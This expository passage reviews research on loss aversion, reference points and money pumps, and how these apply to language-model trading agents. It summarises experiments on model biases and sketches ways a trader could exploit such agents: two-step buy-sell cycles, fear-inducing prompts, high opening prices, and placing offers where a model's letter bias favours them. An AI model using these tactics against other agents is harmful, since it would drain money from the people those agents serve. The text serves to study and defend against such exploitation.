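Lanier and colleagues study a broader measure, the total money pump, which is the most a trader could make from the shopper's whole record. They prove that it equals the smallest amount she could have overspent to get the same total satisfaction, whichever standard utility function she has. They also show that, over a long enough time, a trader who knew only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs could make as much on average as one who foresaw each purchase.

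But this total also includes money that a sensible shopper might be happy to spend. Suppose she buys one box of chocolates for $1 in November and two boxes for $2 each in December, perhaps because she wants more chocolate at Christmas. She could have saved a dollar by buying two boxes in November and one in December, so the total money pump is $1. The narrower index is zero, because the dollar she spent in November would not have bought two boxes that month.

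Even the narrower index may pick up changes in a household's needs, such as a new baby or a visit from relatives. It can also pick up the effects of out-of-date price information. If the fruit shopper relied on last month's prices and thought apples were expensive in January and cheap in February, she would buy fewer apples in January than in February. Lanier and colleagues show that a shopper with fixed preferences who acts on old prices can leave a record that looks irrational.

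A fixed aspiration level could produce a money pump too. According to Lanier and colleagues, the total money pump also equals a measure of wasted satisfaction that Allen and Rehbeck interpret as a sign of satisficing. A shopper who takes the first basket she finds good enough will sometimes pay more than she needs to, even if her standard never changes.

Conversely, a household with a moving reference point may have an index of zero because prices never changed in a way that exposed an inconsistency. Blow and Crawford also proved that researchers who don't know the reference points can make up ones that fit any record of purchases. Researchers therefore can't tell from the index, whether high or low, if the reference point moved.

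Even a pawnshop's books would not be direct evidence of a money pump, because they would not show whether a customer thought the fee worth paying. Suppose she sells her ring for $100 at the end of every month and buys it back for $120 after payday. Every month she ends up with her ring and $20 less, but she may need the cash for a week and be willing to pay $20 for it.

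## Tests on language models

Researchers have to guess at the reference points of investors or shoppers, but they can set a language model's reference point themselves. They can tell the model what it owns, what it paid or what its rivals earn, then clear the conversation and ask again with one detail changed. The results have practical uses, since the trading platform Robinhood, for example, already lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them (Marks and Vollberg, 2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*).

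Language models learn from human-written text, so they may have picked up human loss aversion and the resulting reluctance to trade, which makes people hard to pump. Alternatively, they may have picked up people's inconsistencies without that reluctance, which would make them easier to exploit.

### Loss aversion in choices

Marks and Vollberg asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble, with gains and losses from £0.20 to £12. They ran each model 30 times, treated every run as a separate participant, and fitted prospect theory to the choices. Their estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The classic estimate for people is 2.25, and a recent estimate from an analysis of many studies is about 1.96.

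Suppose an agent values a mug at $5 and judges every trade only by its gains and losses, leaving out the intrinsic-value term used in the earlier mug example. It will pay up to 5/λ dollars for the mug and sell it for 5λ dollars or more.

| λ | Most it will pay | Least it will accept | Result for a trader who sells it the mug and buys it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | $5.68 | $4.40 | gains up to about $1.28 a round |
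| 1.04 | $4.81 | $5.20 | loses at least $0.39 a round |
| 1.59 | $3.14 | $7.95 | loses at least $4.81 a round |
| 2 | $2.50 | $10.00 | loses at least $7.50 a round |

In the simplest case, any λ of at least 1 blocks the cycle, but a λ close to 1 protects only against small inconsistencies in how the agent values the mug. Suppose an agent with λ = 1.04 values the mug at $5.50 when it buys and at $4.90 when it sells. It will pay up to $5.29 and accept as little as $5.10, so a trader can make 19 cents a round. With λ = 2, a trader could not exploit the same inconsistency, because the agent would pay at most $2.75 and ask for at least $9.80.

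An agent can also be safe without any loss aversion if it values things consistently. A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff follows a fixed ranking, which rules out a cycle. Five of the nine models came close to this. They took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o mini had neither protection, and took the gamble 54% of the time even when it was worth less.

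### Outcomes rated one at a time

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate, from −50 to 50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose each amount. The answers show how a model rates an outcome when there is nothing to compare it with. Marks and Vollberg stress that the answers are not evidence that models feel anything.

Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the highest possible score to gains of £6 or more, but only about half the lowest possible score to losses of that size. An agent that traded on these ratings would be like the mug buyer with λ = 0.8, who enjoys swapping for its own sake. A model not yet trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern, so the pattern may come from the text that models learn from.

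The ratings also showed extreme diminishing sensitivity. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, rated a £10 gain only about one and a half times as high as a £1 gain. This pattern would suit the scheme that worked on Omar, in which a trader hands over goods bit by bit and takes them back all at once.

When these two models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, they rated the £10 gain between seven and ten times as high as the £1 gain. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and turned into a slight preference for avoiding losses in Kimi K2.5. A choice also presents outcomes together, which may be why the models' choices showed so little of the pattern in their separate ratings. The danger of being money-pumped is therefore greatest for an agent that scores each offer in a separate prompt and then trades on the scores.

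### Fear in the prompt

A few words in the prompt can also change a model's loss aversion. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models coin tosses with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and let it write out its reasoning before answering. Its λ was about 1, but it refused every toss when the prompt told it to act as if it were afraid.

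In theory, this allows the same kind of cycle as Dana's. A toss that wins $14 or loses $5 is worth $4.50 on average. A trader could sell it to the calm model for $4, frighten the model, and take the toss back for nothing, because the frightened model would choose to have no toss. The trader could repeat this once the model was calm again. But Tak and colleagues directly instructed the model to simulate the emotion, and a frightening message from a trader might have a much weaker effect. They also did not give the model a chance to buy a toss and then give it up.

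### Selling prices below buying prices

People usually ask more for a mug than they would pay for it. Tak and colleagues found the opposite in language models. They either told a model that it had just received a new item and asked for the lowest price at which it would sell, or told it that it did not own the item and asked for the highest price it would pay. The items were everyday goods such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella.

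Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17, and its average buying price was $7.89. The average selling price was also lower than the average buying price for the other models tested, which included a larger Qwen3 and models from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

If an agent acted on such prices, a trader could pump it in two steps:

1. He sells it an item for $7.89.
2. He buys the item back for $5.17.

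The agent is now $2.72 poorer and owns what it owned before, so the trader can start again. The agent's reference point only has to change from not owning the item to owning it, and each trade does that automatically. But Tak and colleagues asked for prices without running any trades. A model that had just paid $7.89 might refuse to sell for $5.17, as a person probably would.

They also tried two other descriptions of the sale, in case the model took a request to sell as a sign that it wanted to get rid of the item.

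| What the prompt told Qwen3-4B | Average price |
|---|---|
| It does not own the item and may buy it | $7.89 |
| It has just received the item | $5.17 |
| It received the item as a gift and someone wants to buy it | $4.13 |
| It bought the item and now wants to get rid of it | $3.84 |

Wanting to get rid of the item can't fully explain the gap, because the price stayed low even when a buyer approached the model about a gift. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to name fair prices instead of prices that favor themselves. If so, a model that trades on someone's behalf may pay more than it needs to when it buys and accept less than it could get when it sells.

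The last row of the table is closest to the second step of the pump, because in that row the model has bought the item. At that price, the trader would make $4.05 a round. However, the prompt also told the model that it wanted to get rid of the item, and a real trader would have to persuade it of that.

### Consistent choices alongside inconsistent prices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that if a model's choices form a cycle, someone could use a money pump to take money from the person the model acts for. They tested twelve models with pairs of investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

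To look for cycles, Buchanan and Foster asked about A and B, B and C, and A and C in separate sessions. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, they checked whether it also preferred A to C. Eleven models passed this test at least 95.7% of the time, and four always passed. The exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, passed 85.7% of the time. In the other cases, its preferences formed a loop like Alex's. Some of these loops may be due to chance, because they had to estimate the model's preferences from repeated answers.

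These results are compatible with the reversed prices because Tak and colleagues compared the prices a model gave as an owner with those it gave as a buyer, whereas Buchanan and Foster's models owned none of the portfolios. As in Munro and Sugden's theory, a model's choices may be consistent at each reference point and still allow cycles when the reference point changes. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, which passed the test for cycles 95.7% of the time but had an average selling price below its average buying price.

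Buchanan and Foster also found that irrelevant features of a question could affect the answer. When they offered the models two identical portfolios labelled A and B, Llama 3.1 8B split its choices about 58 to 42, but Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several others almost always chose the same letter. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but a trader could exploit it by charging a fee to exchange a portfolio for an identical one and putting the offer in the position the model favours. The fee would have to be very small, because Buchanan and Foster found the bias only among nearly identical options. Their test for cycles would not detect this weakness, because they averaged over both orders before scoring it.

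Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. In Gemma 4, the most sensitive model, the odds typically changed by a factor of about 15. A change of that size against A would lower the rate at which a model picks A over B from 99.9% to about 98.5%, or from 80% to about 21%. A trader who could predict the direction of the change could therefore use extra options to reverse a weak preference, and other extra options to reverse it again.

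One remedy is to train a fixed preference into the model. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards each of two chosen attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. This training sets how the model weighs risk against return, but it would not necessarily close a gap between buying and selling prices, because that gap depends on ownership.

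### High opening prices

A seller may be able to move a buyer's reference point by opening with a high price, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate with each other over 161 items from online classified advertisements. They ran 322 negotiations in each condition, and in one condition they told the seller to start above its target price.

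Each buyer's score measured how close the final price was to the buyer's target. When GPT-4o played both roles, the buyer's average score fell from −0.04 to −0.41. For an apartment with a buyer's target of $1,530 and a seller's target of $2,550, that drop means paying about $2,537 instead of about $2,273.

In one negotiation over that apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150 without the tactic, and opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450 with it. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o cases that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, buyers reported more satisfaction after paying more. The researchers suggest that these buyers were pleased to have talked the seller down from a high price. This would be a reference-point effect, but it doesn't fit the apartment well, since the buyer got $300 off the opening price with the tactic and $400 off without it. The tactic may also work because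 a seller who opens high is harder to bring down, even if the buyer's view of the item's value doesn't change.

Takenami and colleagues tested whether buyers resisted the tactic better if they reasoned at length before replying, as the models o1 and QwQ do, or if they knew about it.

| Buyer | Fall in score when unaware of the tactic | Fall in score when told about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
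| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, o1 did no better than GPT-4o. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, even without a warning. When QwQ was warned, the tactic had no effect on its average score. Information about the tactic seems to help models, as it seems to help people whom experimenters have pumped or taught about pumps.

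After a model overpays for an apartment, the trader would have to buy it back for less, by opening with a low offer, to complete the cycle. According to Takenami and colleagues, an earlier study by Xia and others found that buyers could lower the agreed price this way. A test for a money pump would have to use both tactics on the same model, with the same item.

### Bids that follow rivals or the wording of the rules

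In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever anyone else does. These auctions therefore test whether a model can keep to a fixed threshold. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran such auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each auction had three bidders, and the item was worth between $0 and $49 to each of them.

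On average, the models bid $2.67 less than the item was worth to them. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the description of the payoffs without changing the payoffs. When the prompt gave the models starting money and described the outcomes as losses from it, they underbid by $3.44. When it described the payment as a deduction from their endowment, they underbid by $3.40. Neither change was statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts tested, so this is weak evidence that framing payoffs as gains or losses affects a model's bids.

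Prompting models to consider what the other bidders would do had a clearer effect. It raised the average size of their errors from $3.16 to $3.93, and all four models got worse. In one written plan, GPT-4o predicted that the others would bid between $25 and $30, and bid $31 for an item worth $33 to it. If a rival had bid $32, GPT-4o would have missed a gain of $1. Like Mira, it based its threshold on its rivals, but here it could only miss a gain, not go through a cycle of trades.

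The models did better in an auction where the price rises step by step and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. Their average bids were $0.10 to $1.20 too low, compared with $0.50 to $5.30 too low in the sealed auctions. No model stayed in much beyond what the item was worth to it. Zhu and colleagues did not show the bidders when others dropped out, so the models could not follow their rivals' behaviour.

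The newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) made almost no errors in the sealed auction, missing by about 3 cents on average. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 missed by an average of $8.70. In many cases it worked out the correct strategy for a different auction, in which the winner pays their own bid and the best bid is two thirds of the item's value. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. So whether a newer model keeps to a threshold may depend on how the rules are described.

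### The disposition effect in simulated markets

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had fourteen models trade shares of one stock. Some markets had 20 copies of a single model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. In each of 20 rounds, a share paid 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. The models knew the odds. Since the expected payment was 0.70, a share was worth 0.70/0.05 = 14 in every round. At the end, the experimenters bought back all the shares at a fixed price.

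The models were 5.0 percentage points more likely to place more sell orders than buy orders when the last price was above the average price they had paid. The difference fell to 3.9 points after Ouyang and Sui controlled for differences between rounds and between simulations, and to 3.3 points when they also controlled for the models' price forecasts. Ouyang and Sui interpret this as a disposition effect, since the price a trader paid for a share does not affect its current value.

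The design does not rule out that models may have sold because the price was high rather than because they had a gain. Ouyang and Sui treated each model's starting shares as if it had paid 14 for them, so a model that had bought no more shares had a gain when the price was above 14, which is also when selling makes sense. A stricter test would compare, within the same market and round, models that had paid different prices.

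Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists in every model in their sample, but their estimates combine all the models. In the market with only DeepSeek V3, the price hardly ever left 14, so the traders had almost no gains or losses to react to. In the Llama 3.1 70B market, prices typically differed from 14 by almost 11.

The models also expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise, they typically forecast a further rise of 4% to 6% over the next ten rounds, although the share's true value was fixed. They bought more when they expected higher prices. In this they resemble Mr. X, the investor in Elm Wealth's example whose beliefs other traders could exploit by moving the price. Instructions to avoid such habits made price bubbles smaller, and instructions encouraging them made bubbles larger.

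### Past highs as reference points

An investor can use a share's past peak, as well as its purchase price, as a reference point. If she buys at $300 and the price rises to $400 before falling to $350, she has gained $50 relative to the purchase price but lost $50 relative to the peak. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* and simulate a market in which both comparisons could matter.

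Most of the 1,000 simulated traders followed fixed rules. For the others, Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to buy or sell, while fixed rules set the price. The prompt listed the trader's cash, shares, unrealised gain and past trades, and the highest and lowest prices so far. In these markets, as in real ones, shares close to their all-time high tended to have lower returns afterwards. This pattern did not appear when all the traders followed fixed rules.

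Hashimoto and colleagues also gave several models single decisions to make. Some were more willing to realize gains than losses, and the risk they took depended on both the purchase price and the past high or low. If a model's reference point can switch between these figures, a trader might change the model's decisions by choosing which figure to mention, without moving the price. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to imitate human investors and did not try to exploit the models in this way.

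### Testing a complete cycle

An experimenter could test for a money pump directly by giving a model some cash and a mug, then repeatedly offering to buy and sell the mug at prices the model had named earlier. The model would have to be free to refuse each offer, unlike the participants whom Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien held to their earlier answers. The newest models would be the most informative to test, because the exact prices that Tak and colleagues report come from a model with only four billion parameters, and companies have since released far more capable ones.

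The result would also depend on whether the model could see its earlier trades. Most of these experiments put each question in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't notice that it was about to sell a mug for less than it had just paid. When Marks and Vollberg showed GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 their own earlier ratings, their new ratings became more proportional to the amounts, though less so than when the models rated everything at once. An experimenter could therefore run the cycle twice, once showing the model its past trades and once hiding them. If the pump worked only when the trades were hidden, giving the agent a record of them might be enough to protect it.

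A developer could also add a fixed rule outside the model, for example that the agent must never sell anything for less than it paid. This would stop the two-step pump at the second trade, whatever prices the model output. But it would also force the agent to keep every share that had fallen below its purchase price, even when it had good reason to sell, which is the most extreme form of the disposition effect.
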